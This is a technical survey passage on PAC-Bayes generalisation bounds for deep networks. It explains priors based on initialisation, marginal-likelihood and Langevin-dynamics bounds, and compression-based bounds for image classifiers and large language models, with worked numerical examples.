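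The untrained prior is still in use in 2026, mainly as a baseline. *From Privacy to Generalization* (2026) compares its own priors, trained on the data under a privacy constraint, with a data-independent Gaussian on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and bases the Gaussian results on the work of García-Pérez and colleagues. Other researchers no longer measure distances between weights. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) bounds a trained network's error through the quality of its internal representations, without adding noise to the weights or changing the training. Its best bounds are 2.6% on MNIST and 12.4% on CIFAR-10, the latter for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network. It also gives a nonvacuous bound of 44.6% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

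## The view that random initialisation is a prior over functions

A prior centred on w₀ depends on one draw from the initial distribution. Another approach uses the whole initial distribution as the prior and compares the functions that networks compute instead of their weights. Networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units then count as one function, which removes the symmetry problem that led Dziugaite and Roy to centre their prior on w₀. The bound depends on how likely a randomly initialised network is to compute a given function.

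### From weights to functions

The rule that takes a setting of the weights to the function it computes is the "parameter-function map", a term from Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Drawing the weights from the initial distribution gives every function f a probability:

P(f) = the probability that a randomly initialised network computes f.

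Even a single unit gives an uneven P. Suppose its input x is 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 if wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise, where w and b are independent draws from the same Gaussian around zero. There are four possible functions. The output for x = 0 depends on the sign of b, and the output for x = 1 on the sign of w + b. These signs agree three-quarters of the time, because b contributes to both. The constant functions "always 0" and "always 1" therefore have a probability of 37.5% each, and the two functions that depend on the input have 12.5% each.

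In larger networks the differences are enormous. Valle-Pérez and colleagues took a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) functions, and the network can compute almost all of them. They drew random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7r). If this pattern holds for functions too rare to appear in the sample, the most common function appears in about 1% of draws, and P varies over some 39 orders of magnitude. Changing the distribution of the weights made very little difference.

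Many settings of the weights give the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. Reordering the units or rescaling the weights can leave the function unchanged, and so can small changes to the weights that keep every output on the same side of its threshold. Roughly speaking, few such changes preserve a function that depends on a precise combination of many units, whereas most of the weights can vary without changing a simple function.

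The usual definition of simplicity here is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the function's list of outputs. Nobody can compute it in general, so Valle-Pérez and colleagues used a Lempel–Ziv measure, which is based on how well repeated patterns allow one to compress the list. All the functions with high probability had low complexity. They had expected this from a theorem about a wide class of input-output maps, which says that

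P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the approximate complexity and a and b depend on the map but not on f. The theorem does not prove that P is uneven. It implies only that any function with a high probability must be simple.

### The marginal-likelihood bound

Let U(S) be the set of functions that fit every example in the training sample S. Its total probability, P(U(S)), is the chance that an untrained network gets the whole sample right. In Bayesian statistics, this is called the marginal likelihood.

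Suppose that training picked among the perfect fits in proportion to P. The posterior would then be Q*(f) = P(f)/P(U(S)) for the functions in U(S), and zero for all others. The ratio Q*(f)/P(f) is the same for every function in U(S), so the divergence is simply

KL(Q*‖P) = log( 1/P(U(S)) ).

The training error is zero, and kl(0‖e) equals −log(1 − e). Valle-Pérez and colleagues therefore obtain

−log( 1 − e(Q*) ) ≤ ( log(1/P(U(S))) + log(2m/δ) ) / (m − 1).

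Suppose the single unit's only training example gives the input 0 the label 1. Two functions fit it, "always 1" and "1 − x", and their total probability is one half. The penalty is therefore log 2, or 0.69 nats, and Q* picks "always 1" with probability three quarters.

If P assigned labels by fair coin tosses, it would get all m binary labels right with probability 2^(−m). The penalty would then be m log 2, and the upper limit on the true error would be just over 50%. In a two-class problem, the bound is therefore informative only if random networks fit the labels more often than coin tosses do. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, describe the choice of P as a bet on which functions are likely to appear.

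SGD may not follow Q* exactly. If Q is any distribution over perfect fits, then

KL(Q‖P) = log( 1/P(U(S)) ) + KL(Q‖Q*).

This follows from writing Q/P as (Q/Q*) · (Q*/P) and taking the average logarithm. Moderate departures from Q* therefore add little to KL(Q‖P). If SGD never gives a function more than ten times its probability under Q*, the second term, KL(Q‖Q*), is at most log 10, or 2.3 nats.

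### Estimating the chance of a perfect fit

P(U(S)) is far too small to measure by drawing random networks until one fits, so Valle-Pérez and colleagues used a known result about very wide networks. As the layers become infinitely wide, a random network's outputs on any finite set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution, with covariances determined by the network's design. This limit is called a Gaussian process. P(U(S)) is then the probability that a Gaussian vector, with one entry per training picture, has the right sign in every entry. This probability has no exact formula, so they approximated it with a standard method called expectation propagation.

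They checked the Gaussian-process step on ten MNIST images, few enough to count the labellings directly using ten million random networks with two hidden layers of 784 units. The frequencies agreed very well with the Gaussian-process probabilities. On sets of 1,000 inputs, expectation propagation and a cruder approximation differed by less than about 10% in log-probability. The results are estimates of a bound, not guarantees, because nobody has rigorously bounded the approximation errors.

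The main experiment used 10,000 training examples each from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with each dataset's ten classes merged into two. All the networks reached zero training error.

| Data | Network | Test error | Estimated bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | convolutional | 2.3% | 13.4% |
| MNIST | fully connected | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | convolutional | 7.1% | 17.5% |
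| Fashion-MNIST | fully connected | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional | 32.0% | 48.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | fully connected | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The 13.4% in the first row corresponds to a penalty of about 1,430 nats, so roughly one random network in 10⁶²⁰ would label all 10,000 pictures correctly. Coin tosses would do so once in 10³⁰¹⁰. On CIFAR-10, the fully connected network has a bound above 50%, so its estimated chance of fitting the labels is lower than that of coin tosses. This can happen because a prior that strongly favours simple functions must give many other functions less than an equal share of the probability.

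The bounds are loose, but they rise and fall with the test error. When Valle-Pérez and colleagues replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones, the bound and the test error both rose on all three datasets. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found the same for ResNet-50. As training data increases, ResNet-50's test error falls fastest on MNIST and slowest on CIFAR-10, and the marginal-likelihood bound reproduces the order of the datasets and the differences in slope. A weight-space PAC-Bayes measure centred on the origin gave almost the same values for all three.

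The bound depends only on the network's design and the data, so its value is the same for any optimiser or learning rate. Zhang and Louis point out that it therefore cannot explain any effect of the training procedure on generalisation. A Gaussian process also cannot represent feature learning, in which the early layers adapt to the data.

### Weakening the bias towards simple functions

A correlation between P and good generalisation might have some other cause. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) ran a better test in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* by changing P and checking whether generalisation changed with it. They again used functions of seven binary inputs, but with a ten-layer network whose units apply tanh, an S-shaped function, instead of max(x, 0). A larger spread σ of the initial weights weakens the bias towards simple functions in tanh networks, but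 has little effect in networks that use max(x, 0).

The number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so most functions are complex. If P(f) shrinks as 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any given complexity. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found roughly this at σ = 1. At σ = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but they were so few that random networks nearly always computed complex ones.

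They then trained both kinds of network to fit 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly and tested them on the other 64. For simple target functions, the network with σ = 1 made far fewer errors. It usually learned a function somewhat simpler than the target, whereas the network with σ = 8 usually learned one that was too complex. Both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picks uniformly among the 2⁶⁴ perfect fits does no better than chance on any target.

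The spread of the initial weights also affects how gradient descent behaves, so this experiment alone does not show that the prior is responsible. Mingard, Rees and colleagues therefore predicted the results without using SGD. For each level of complexity, they took the error of the most accurate functions at that level and multiplied the level's prior probability by (1 − error)^m, the chance that a function with that error fits m random examples. The product closely matched the complexities of the functions that a variant of SGD found, for three targets and several sizes of training set. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a larger σ and more layers also increased test error, but these problems were too large to repeat the prediction.

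### Does SGD sample in proportion to the prior?

Everything so far relies on SGD reaching each perfect fit with roughly its probability under Q*. The most detailed test of this is *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020). They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to separate even from odd digits, using 10,000 MNIST pictures and a million random initialisations. They stopped each run once a full pass through the data gave no training errors. They described each function by its labels on 100 test pictures, which allows about 1.3 × 10³⁰ different functions. They then drew another million functions from the Gaussian-process version of Q*.

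The two samples shared 913 functions. These made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the draws from Q*, and for most of them the two probabilities differed by less than a factor of ten. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in both cases. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for Q*. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, for a recurrent network on film reviews, and for several variants of SGD. They conclude that the prior is the main reason these networks generalise, and that SGD makes only a secondary difference.

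Chiang and colleagues reached a compatible result in 2022 without using gradients. One of their methods draws random weights until a network fits the training data, according to Scherlis and Belrose's *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025). On very simple tasks, the networks found this way generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent.

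However, the agreement on 100 test pictures is weaker evidence for the bound than it looks. The divergence KL(Q‖Q*) in the formula above is between distributions over complete functions, and restricting these to 100 pictures can reduce it but not increase it. A gap of 2 nats on the test pictures is compatible with a gap of hundreds or thousands of nats on all possible pictures. An extra 1,000 nats would raise the 13.4% bound in the table to about 21.7%.

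The Gaussian process is also only an approximation of a finite network. Mingard and colleagues mention that Wenzel and colleagues, who approximated finite networks with Monte Carlo methods in 2020, found larger differences between SGD and Bayesian sampling. In Mingard and colleagues' own experiments, the neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent with infinitely small steps on infinitely wide networks, missed functions that made up about a third of the SGD runs. They could only guess that the tiny step size was the cause.

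One can also deliberately make SGD choose a function that has no errors on the training set S but many on new data, by requiring the network to fit an "attack set" A of extra examples with wrong labels as well as S. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) acknowledges that the marginal-likelihood bound fails to predict this, because P(U(S)) stays the same while the test error rises. The PAC-Bayes theorem remains valid. If training picks in proportion to P among the functions that fit both S and A, the correct penalty is log(1/P(U(S ∪ A))), which is much larger. So P(U(S)) is a good guide only if nothing else in the training procedure affects which function is chosen.

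Scherlis and Belrose consider it "likely false" that training real networks amounts to Bayesian sampling. Near a minimum of the loss, gradient descent narrows the spread of the weights much faster in steep directions than in flat ones, which gives a different distribution from the Bayesian posterior. They find a weaker claim more plausible: the chance of ending up in a given low-loss region is proportional to the region's total prior probability, regardless of how training distributes the weights within it.

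### The chance of drawing a trained network

The same paper estimates how much prior probability surrounds a particular trained network. Scherlis and Belrose start at the trained weights, choose a random direction, and find the distance at which the network's predictions have changed by a set amount, usually an average divergence of 0.01 nats. They calculate how much of the initial distribution lies between the trained weights and that point, then average over many directions.

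In millions of dimensions, this average depends almost entirely on rare directions in which one can go very far. A sample of ordinary directions misses them, so the estimate is millions of orders of magnitude too small. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample the flatter directions more often and correct for this in the average. They find these directions using gradient statistics that Adam, a common variant of SGD, already stores. Large overestimates are very unlikely with this method, so they treat higher estimates as more accurate.

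For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose estimate a probability of one in 10^(360,000,000), which is a penalty of about 830 million nats, or 39 bits per weight. Storing each weight in the usual 32-bit format would take fewer bits, so if the estimate is right, the initial distribution is a poor prior for this network. But the true probability may be much higher, and they say they do not know how close their estimates are.

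The figure also covers only a single neighbourhood, in which every network makes nearly the same predictions. P(U(S)) sums the probabilities of all functions that fit the data, wherever their weights lie, and can be larger by a huge factor. The marginal-likelihood bound could therefore still be non-vacuous even if the local volume gave a vacuous one.

Comparisons between networks are more useful. Scherlis and Belrose trained two image networks with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, and "poisoned" one by rewarding it for mistakes on a separate set of pictures. Both fitted the training data, but the poisoned network generalised worse and had the smaller volume at the end. Its volume had been larger for much of the training, but fell below the other's after about 30,000 steps, around when the losses on the validation and poison pictures diverged sharply. This fits the idea that good solutions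 take up more of the initial distribution than bad ones, but it is only one pair of networks.

### Noisy gradient descent stays near the initial distribution

For one kind of training, no assumption about how SGD samples is necessary. Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, limit the divergence from the initial distribution by adding noise during training. The weights w start from a Gaussian P with mean zero and variance σ². A small step of size η then changes them to

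w − η∇L(w) − ηw/(βσ²) + √(2η/β) · (fresh standard Gaussian noise).

Here L is the training loss, and the term with σ² is a weak pull towards zero. The number β is the inverse of the noise temperature, so a large β means little noise. The theory describes the limit of infinitely small steps, known as Langevin dynamics.

The first step of the proof is to find a distribution that this process leaves unchanged. The two downhill terms are the gradient of F(w) = L(w) + ‖w‖²/(2βσ²). If the weights have density p, the downhill motion carries probability at a rate −p∇F, and the noise spreads it at a rate −∇p/β. For p proportional to exp(−βF), the gradient ∇p is −βp∇F, so the two flows cancel. This density is

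p∞(w) = P(w) · exp(−βL(w)) / Z,

where Z makes the total probability 1. It is the Gibbs posterior, with the initial distribution as its prior.

Training may stop long before the weights reach this distribution. The second step deals with that. Let p_t be the distribution of the weights at time t, over all random starting weights and all the noise. Applying the same random update to two distributions can never increase the KL divergence between them, and the update leaves p∞ as it is. Therefore

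KL(p_t‖p∞) ≤ KL(P‖p∞).

Harel and colleagues call this a generalised second law of thermodynamics. If p∞ is uniform, it becomes the familiar statement that entropy does not decrease.

The last step is to replace p∞ with P on the left-hand side. Write L₀ for the average loss at initialisation and L_t for the average at time t. Substituting the formula for p∞ into the two divergences gives

KL(p_t‖P) = KL(p_t‖p∞) − βL_t − log Z,

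KL(P‖p∞) = βL₀ + log Z.

By the inequality from the second step, the unknown log Z cancels, and

KL(p_t‖P) ≤ β(L₀ − L_t) ≤ βL₀.

So the divergence is at most β times the mean initial loss, at any time during training and for any number of weights. With the PAC-Bayes theorem, the average generalisation gap of the networks at time t is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

√( (βL₀ + log(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

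Drawing from this posterior means training a network from scratch with new initial weights, not adding noise to one trained network. Harel and colleagues also give a version of the bound for a single run, which uses the highest possible initial loss instead of the average.

### How much noise the bound requires

Take 50,000 training examples, δ = 0.05 and two classes. A network that is undecided at the start has an initial logistic loss of log 2, or 0.693. For a gap of at most 0.1, we need

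0.693β + 3.0 ≤ 2 · 50,000 · 0.1² = 1,000,

so β can be at most about 1,440. If β equals the number of examples, the limit on the gap is 59 percentage points, which is vacuous for two classes. The kl form of the theorem is more generous to networks that fit well. If the average training error is zero, a β of up to about 7,600 still limits the true error to 10%.

With β = 1,440 and a step size of 0.01, the noise added to each weight at each step has a standard deviation of 0.0037. In a layer with 600 inputs, the initial weights might have a variance of 1/600, or a standard deviation of 0.041. For a weight that has no effect on the loss, the accumulated noise reaches that variance after about 120 steps. By then, little of the initial draw w₀ remains, although the weight still has roughly its initial distribution. The initial distribution therefore matters here rather than the particular draw,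 unlike in Dziugaite and Roy's bound.

Harel and colleagues argue that a β proportional to the number of examples is not unusual. Earlier bounds for noisy gradient descent need at least as much noise, and people who use such methods to sample from a Bayesian posterior often choose a β of this order. In their experiments on small two-class problems, including versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they found noise levels at which large networks still learned and the bound was nonvacuous. They admit these bounds are not very tight. Usefully, one can compute the limit on the gap before training begins.

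The argument does not directly apply to ordinary SGD, whose noise comes from the choice of batches and so differs between directions and may be absent from many of them. Training might then confine the weights to a lower-dimensional surface, and the divergence could be infinite. SGD's steps are also too large for the continuous theory, and a formula for its stationary distribution is rarely available. Removing the pull towards zero also breaks the argument, since P times exp(−βL) is then no longer stationary. Harel and colleagues note that a bound that holds at all times seems to need some restriction of this kind, because without one a flexible enough network would eventually fit random labels.

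The bound is also about the same for random and true labels, because the initial loss is about the same for both. In the example with β = 1,440, a network trained on random labels has a true error of 50%, so its average training error must be at least 40%. Noise this strong prevents memorisation. It may also prevent learning, depending on the data, but the bound can't be used to determine this. Harel and colleagues stress that noise reduces the gap between training and test error but need not reduce the test error.

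### The training error at higher temperatures

With less noise, a large network can fit both kinds of labels, and a penalty of βL₀ becomes useless. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, which first appeared in October 2025, recover the difference from the training errors at higher temperatures. Their starting point is an identity from statistical physics. Let L(γ) be the average training loss under the Gibbs posterior with inverse temperature γ. Then

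KL(Gibbs posterior at β‖P) = the area between the curve L(γ) and its final level L(β), for γ from 0 to β.

This is because the derivative of −log Z with respect to β is the average loss L(β). So −log Z is the area under the loss curve from 0 to β, and subtracting βL(β) gives the divergence. Harel and colleagues' penalty βL₀ is the area of a rectangle that contains the curve. If the loss falls quickly as the temperature drops, the area under the curve is much smaller than the rectangle's.

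For a network with zero training error, drawn from the Gibbs posterior, Maurer and colleagues limit the true error to

2( A + log(2√m/δ) ) / m,

where A is the area under the curve. With 2,000 examples and δ = 0.05, an area of 50 nats gives a limit of 5.7%, and an area of 500 gives 50.7%. They plotted the curve for a network with 400,000 weights on 2,000 MNIST pictures. With little noise it fitted both true and random labels, but with true labels the error was already low at temperatures at which the network could not yet fit random ones.

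The area gives another way to calculate the marginal likelihood. If the loss is the share of mistakes, exp(−βL) is 1 for a perfect fit and shrinks to zero for every other network as β grows. Z therefore approaches P(U(S)), and the area approaches log(1/P(U(S))). In principle, one could estimate the area by training at many temperatures, without a Gaussian process.

The noisy algorithms only approximate the Gibbs posterior, and the known convergence guarantees are too weak to give a rigorous bound on a real problem. Maurer and colleagues add a calibration step that compares the areas for true and random labels and uses the fact that the error on random labels must be one half. The resulting values are just above the test error on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They call this step heuristic, so the values are predictions that the theorem does not guarantee.

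### A prior over data distributions

*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (Vashishtha, October 2026) proposes a Dirichlet process prior on the unknown distribution of the data, instead of starting from the initial weights. A Dirichlet process is a probability distribution over probability distributions. It has a base distribution, here a uniform one, and a number α that sets how much weight the prior gets relative to the data. After n examples, the posterior is another Dirichlet process, whose base distribution mixes the original one with the observed examples in the proportion α to n.

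A fixed learning algorithm turns each data distribution into a set of weights, so the prior and posterior over data distributions induce a prior and posterior over weights. Passing two distributions through the same algorithm cannot increase the divergence between them. The divergence between the prior and posterior over weights is therefore at most the divergence between the two Dirichlet processes over data distributions, which does not depend on the network's size. To compute a value, Vashishtha divides the space of pictures into 256 cells and uses the exact formula for the divergence between the cell probabilities. For five networks on MNIST with 101,770 to 4.2 million weights, the bounds range from 8.8% to 10.3%.

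The argument has a gap where it divides the space into cells. This division discards information, so the divergence between the cell probabilities is a lower bound on the divergence between the Dirichlet processes, but the proof needs an upper bound. Vashishtha notes that the exact divergence is the supremum over all possible divisions, but the theorem uses the value for only one. With a uniform base distribution, the supremum is infinite because every draw from the posterior gives positive probability to each exact training example, and a draw from the prior almost never does.

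Each reported bound is the network's training error plus the same 8.70 percentage points. This penalty depends on how many pictures fall into each cell, not on their labels. A network that had memorised random labels would therefore receive a bound of 8.7%, although it would get 90% of new pictures wrong.

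## The view that a short description of the change from initialisation is what counts

A prior over networks can also come from a code, which is a way of writing networks as strings of bits. One chooses the code before seeing the data and gives higher prior probability to networks with shorter descriptions. The initial weights matter because they can be treated as known, so the description needs to record only what training changed.

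### From code length to prior weight

Suppose that a sender and a receiver agree on a prefix-free code, in which no message is the beginning of another. If the receiver decodes a run of fair coin tosses, a particular message of K bits comes up with probability 2^(−K). Two different messages can't both begin the same run of tosses, so these probabilities add up to at most 1 and can serve as prior weights. If the posterior puts all its weight on one network h, the divergence is

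KL(Q‖P) = log(1/P(h)) = K log 2,

or about 0.69 nats per bit. The bound then covers a single ordinary network, without noise in its weights.

If the code is not prefix-free, the receiver also needs to know where the message ends. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, suggest spreading the prior evenly over all lengths up to 2⁷² bits, which adds 72 log 2, or 50 nats. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, instead add 2 log K, where K is the message length in bits. This is 16 nats for a message of 3,000 bits. Ideally K is the Kolmogorov complexity, but the length reached by any real compression method is an upper limit on it, so it also gives a valid bound.

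The initial weights add nothing to the message, because the sender and receiver can agree on the random seed before seeing the data. Including a 32-bit seed in the message would add only 22 nats. An untrained network with a million weights therefore has a description length of almost zero, even though a list of its weights looks like noise and no compression program could shorten it much.

### Training in a random subspace

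Lotfi and colleagues use this by limiting how training can change the weights. Let w₀ be the D initial weights, and let A be a random matrix with D rows and d columns, where d is much smaller than D. The network's weights are

w = w₀ + Az,

and training adjusts only z, a list of d numbers. Every network it can reach lies on a d-dimensional flat surface through w₀. Chunyuan Li and colleagues had introduced this kind of training in 2018 to measure how many dimensions a task needs. A full matrix A would be too large to use, so Lotfi and colleagues build it from two much smaller random matrices. The same seed can generate A and w₀, so the message needs to contain only z.

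Each coordinate of z is then rounded to one of a few levels, often seven. Training continues for another 30 passes through the data, adjusting the coordinates and the levels together to reduce the damage from rounding. Arithmetic coding then gives common levels shorter codes. It needs at most about dH + 2 bits, where H is the entropy of the level frequencies in bits. The message also includes each level's value in 16 bits and its frequency in about log₂ d bits.

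The best d depends on the data. A larger d lets the network fit the training set better but lengthens the message. Lotfi and colleagues try different values for d, for the number of levels and for other settings, and encode the chosen combination in the message. With N combinations this takes log₂ N bits, the same small correction that a union bound would add.

A change with a short description can still move the weights far from initialisation. If all the levels were ten times as large, z and the change in the weights would also be ten times as large, but each level would still take 16 bits, so the message would stay the same length. Under the Gaussian prior with a fixed variance, the divergence would be a hundred times as large. Conversely, a tiny change to every weight can need a very long message if the changes have no pattern.

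### A worked example

Take 60,000 training pictures, d = 1,000 coordinates and seven levels with an entropy of 2.5 bits, and suppose that we tried 720 combinations of settings. The message contains:

| Part of the message | Bits |
|---|---|
| Coordinates: 1,000 × 2.5 + 2 | 2,502 |
| Levels and frequencies: 7 × (16 + 10) | 182 |
| Choice of settings: log₂ 720, rounded up | 10 |
| Total | 2,694 |

This is 1,867 nats, and marking the end of the message adds 2 log 2,694, or 16. With δ = 0.05, the right-hand side of the Langford–Seeger theorem is

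(1,883 + 14)/59,999 = 0.0316 nats per example.

If the network misclassifies 4% of its training images, the kl form of the bound limits its true error to 10.9%, while the square-root relaxation gives a limit of 16.6%.

Doubling d to 2,000 at the same entropy raises the penalty to 0.0606 nats per example. The training error would then have to fall to just under 2% for the bound to improve.

These numbers are close to a real case. Lotfi and colleagues obtained a bound of 11.6% on ten-class MNIST for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, with d = 1,000, seven levels and a compressed size of 0.38 KB, or about 3,100 bits.

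### Image classifiers

Zhou and colleagues had earlier compressed the weights themselves, not the change from w₀. They set most weights to zero ("pruning"), rounded the rest, and encoded their positions and values. They also added Gaussian noise to these remaining weights to lower the divergence. For LeNet-5 on MNIST, the effective size was 6.23 KB and the bound on the error rate was 46%.

They also gave the first nonvacuous bound for ImageNet, a dataset of about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 classes. A small network called MobileNet, with 67% of its weights pruned, had an effective size of 350 KB and got 35% of the training pictures wrong. The bound on its true error was 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing.

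Lotfi and colleagues reduced the ImageNet bound to 93.5% (94.1% in the paper's text) with a compressed size of 46 KB. This is a smaller advance than the drop in size suggests. The published size and bound imply that the compressed network misclassifies nearly three quarters of its training images, so most of the bound is now training error.

The gains were larger on smaller datasets. The table shows the bounds for networks that start from random weights and for those that start from weights trained on another dataset. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

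| Data | Random start | Size | Pre-trained start | Size | Pre-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 0.4 KB | 9.0% | 0.4 KB | SVHN |
| Fashion-MNIST | 32.8% | 0.8 KB | 28.2% | 0.9 KB | CIFAR-10 |
| SVHN | 36.1% | 1.3 KB | 29.1% | 1.4 KB | ImageNet |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 1.2 KB | 35.1% | 1.0 KB | ImageNet |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | 4.1 KB | 81.3% | 2.8 KB | ImageNet |

The MNIST bound with a random start is about half the 21.7% that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained with a Gaussian prior centred on the initial weights. The CIFAR-10 bound of 58.2% also uses no data for the prior. The higher bounds that García-Pérez and colleagues reported in 2025 are therefore not the first nonvacuous bounds with such a prior, though they may be the first with a Gaussian one.

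Lotfi and colleagues also replaced the subspace with pruning and kept the rounding and the arithmetic coding. The MNIST bound rose to 47.9% with a compressed size of 6.5 KB, and the CIFAR-10 bound became vacuous at 57.8 KB. This is good evidence that the subspace method works, but weaker evidence that the initial weights matter, because pruning both moves weights to zero instead of leaving them near w₀ and needs bits to record which weights survive.

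The method does not explain why large networks do well. On CIFAR-10, the best bound came from a network with only slightly more weights than there were training images. Larger networks compressed by a greater factor, but they were still larger after compression.

### Why random labels have no short description

The code length separates true labels from random ones. With ten classes, 50,000 random labels contain 166,000 bits (20.3 KB), and at most one in 2^(c−1) possible sets of labels has a description at least c bits shorter than this. A description of a network that fits all the labels also describes the labels, since anyone with the pictures can run the network to recover the labels. So a network that has memorised random labels almost never has a description much shorter than 166,000 bits, whatever the code.

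That length is log 10, or 2.3 nats, per example. At zero training error, the kl form bounds the true error at no more than 1 − exp(−2.3), or 90%, the error rate of guessing. For the true CIFAR-10 labels, Lotfi and colleagues needed only 8.6 KB to describe both the network and the corrections to its predictions.

Zhou and colleagues saw a similar effect with pruning. They trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 with different shares of random labels. Removing half of the weights caused almost no drop in training accuracy, even when all the labels were random. When they pruned further, accuracy fell faster for the networks trained on more random labels.

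### Starting from pre-trained weights

The argument also holds when w₀ is a pre-trained network instead of a random one, as long as the pre-training data are independent of the examples used for the bound. The prior then favours networks that have short descriptions as changes to the pre-trained one.

Pre-training lowers every bound in the table, but it doesn't always reduce the compressed size, which is the same or slightly larger for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. The improvement on those three datasets must therefore come from a better fit to the training data. For CIFAR-10, the published figures imply that the training error fell from about a third to about 14%. Part of that drop may be due to the network's design, because Lotfi and colleagues used a larger network, EfficientNet-B0, when they started from ImageNet weights.

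The same group found that the starting weights had a large effect on the bounds for language models. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, trained OpenAI's GPT-2 on two yes-or-no tasks, judging whether two questions have the same meaning and judging whether a sentence is acceptable English. Training from pre-trained weights gave error bounds of 35.3% and 38.9%, respectively. Training from random weights gave 71.7% and 53.4%, both worse than guessing.

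A bound of this kind covers only the fine-tuning. The pre-trained weights may contain an enormous amount of information from their own training data, and the receiver gets all of it for nothing. The bound therefore can't show why the pre-trained network was a good place to start. There is also a practical risk with models trained on text from the web. If the pre-training data include the examples used for the bound, the theorem no longer applies. (Priors that people deliberately train on part of the same sample need a data split to avoid this.)

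### Language models

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its loss on a token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The bound is difficult to apply because this loss has no upper limit (p can be arbitrarily close to zero) and the tokens in a text are not independent.

Lotfi and colleagues (2023) deal with the first difficulty by "prediction smoothing". They mix the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary of V tokens:

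smoothed p = (1 − α)p + α/V.

The loss now can't exceed log₂(V/α), and it lies in an interval of length log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α). The square-root term of the bound is multiplied by this length. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and α = 0.1, the interval is 18.8 bits long, and smoothing raises the loss on any token by at most 0.15 bits. The message includes the choice of α, so one can pick the best value from a list after training.

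To address the second difficulty, they treat each document as one example, because documents can be independent draws even though the tokens within them are not. But there are far fewer documents than tokens, so the message has to be extremely short. They therefore restrict the change from the random initial weights in two ways. They use LoRA, which makes the change to each selected weight matrix a product of two thin matrices, and they require the entries of those thin matrices to lie in a random subspace.

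The result was the first nonvacuous bound for a large language model. For a model with the GPT-2 architecture and 124 million weights, the upper bound on the expected loss was 12.12 bits per token, against 15.62 for random guessing, and the upper bound on the next-token error rate was 96.4%. The model often wrote ungrammatical text.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count every token as an example. They take each token's actual loss and subtract the loss expected given the preceding text. This difference averages zero whatever the preceding text was, so the running total is a martingale. Azuma's inequality limits such totals in the same way that Hoeffding's inequality limits sums of independent terms. The number of examples m in the bound becomes the number of tokens, which was 9 billion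 for one of their datasets and 1.2 trillion for the other.

The left-hand side of the bound also changes, to the expected loss when the next token is drawn afresh after each context in the training text. Lotfi and colleagues (2024) argue that predicting these tokens still requires generalisation, because many different tokens could follow most contexts. They also estimated this loss for several GPT-2 models and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. The guarantee is still weaker than a bound for new documents, because it does not cover new contexts.

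| Model | Weights | What the message describes | Bound (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, LoRA in a subspace, by document | 124 million | change from random weights | 12.12 |
| GPT-2, LoRA in a subspace, by document | 849 million | change from random weights | 12.01 |
| GPT-2, LoRA, by token | 124 million | change from random weights | 7.85 |
| GPT-2, rounded after training, by token | 124 million | the weights themselves | 7.61 |
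| GPT-2, rounded after training, by token | 774 million | the weights themselves | 10.47 |
| LLaMA2, rounded to 2 bits, by token | 7 billion | the weights themselves | 4.28 |
| LLaMA2, rounded to 2 bits, by token | 70 billion | the weights themselves | 6.39 |

When a model is trained on billions of tokens, its initial weights stop mattering. The rounded GPT-2 has a slightly better bound than the LoRA model, even though its message does not use a random seed. The bounds for Meta's LLaMA2 models do not involve their initial weights. However, a message that lists every weight grows in proportion to the model's size, and the bounds get worse as models grow from 124 to 774 million weights and from 7 to 70 billion.

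### Bounds that improve with scale

In practice, larger language models generalise better. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, derived a bound that can follow this trend when the training data grow along with the model. Let C be the description length in nats divided by the number of training tokens, ignoring a small term for δ. With losses now in nats, the expected loss of the smoothed model is at most

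training loss + C log V + τ√C + √(2C),

where τ measures how much the loss varies from token to token.
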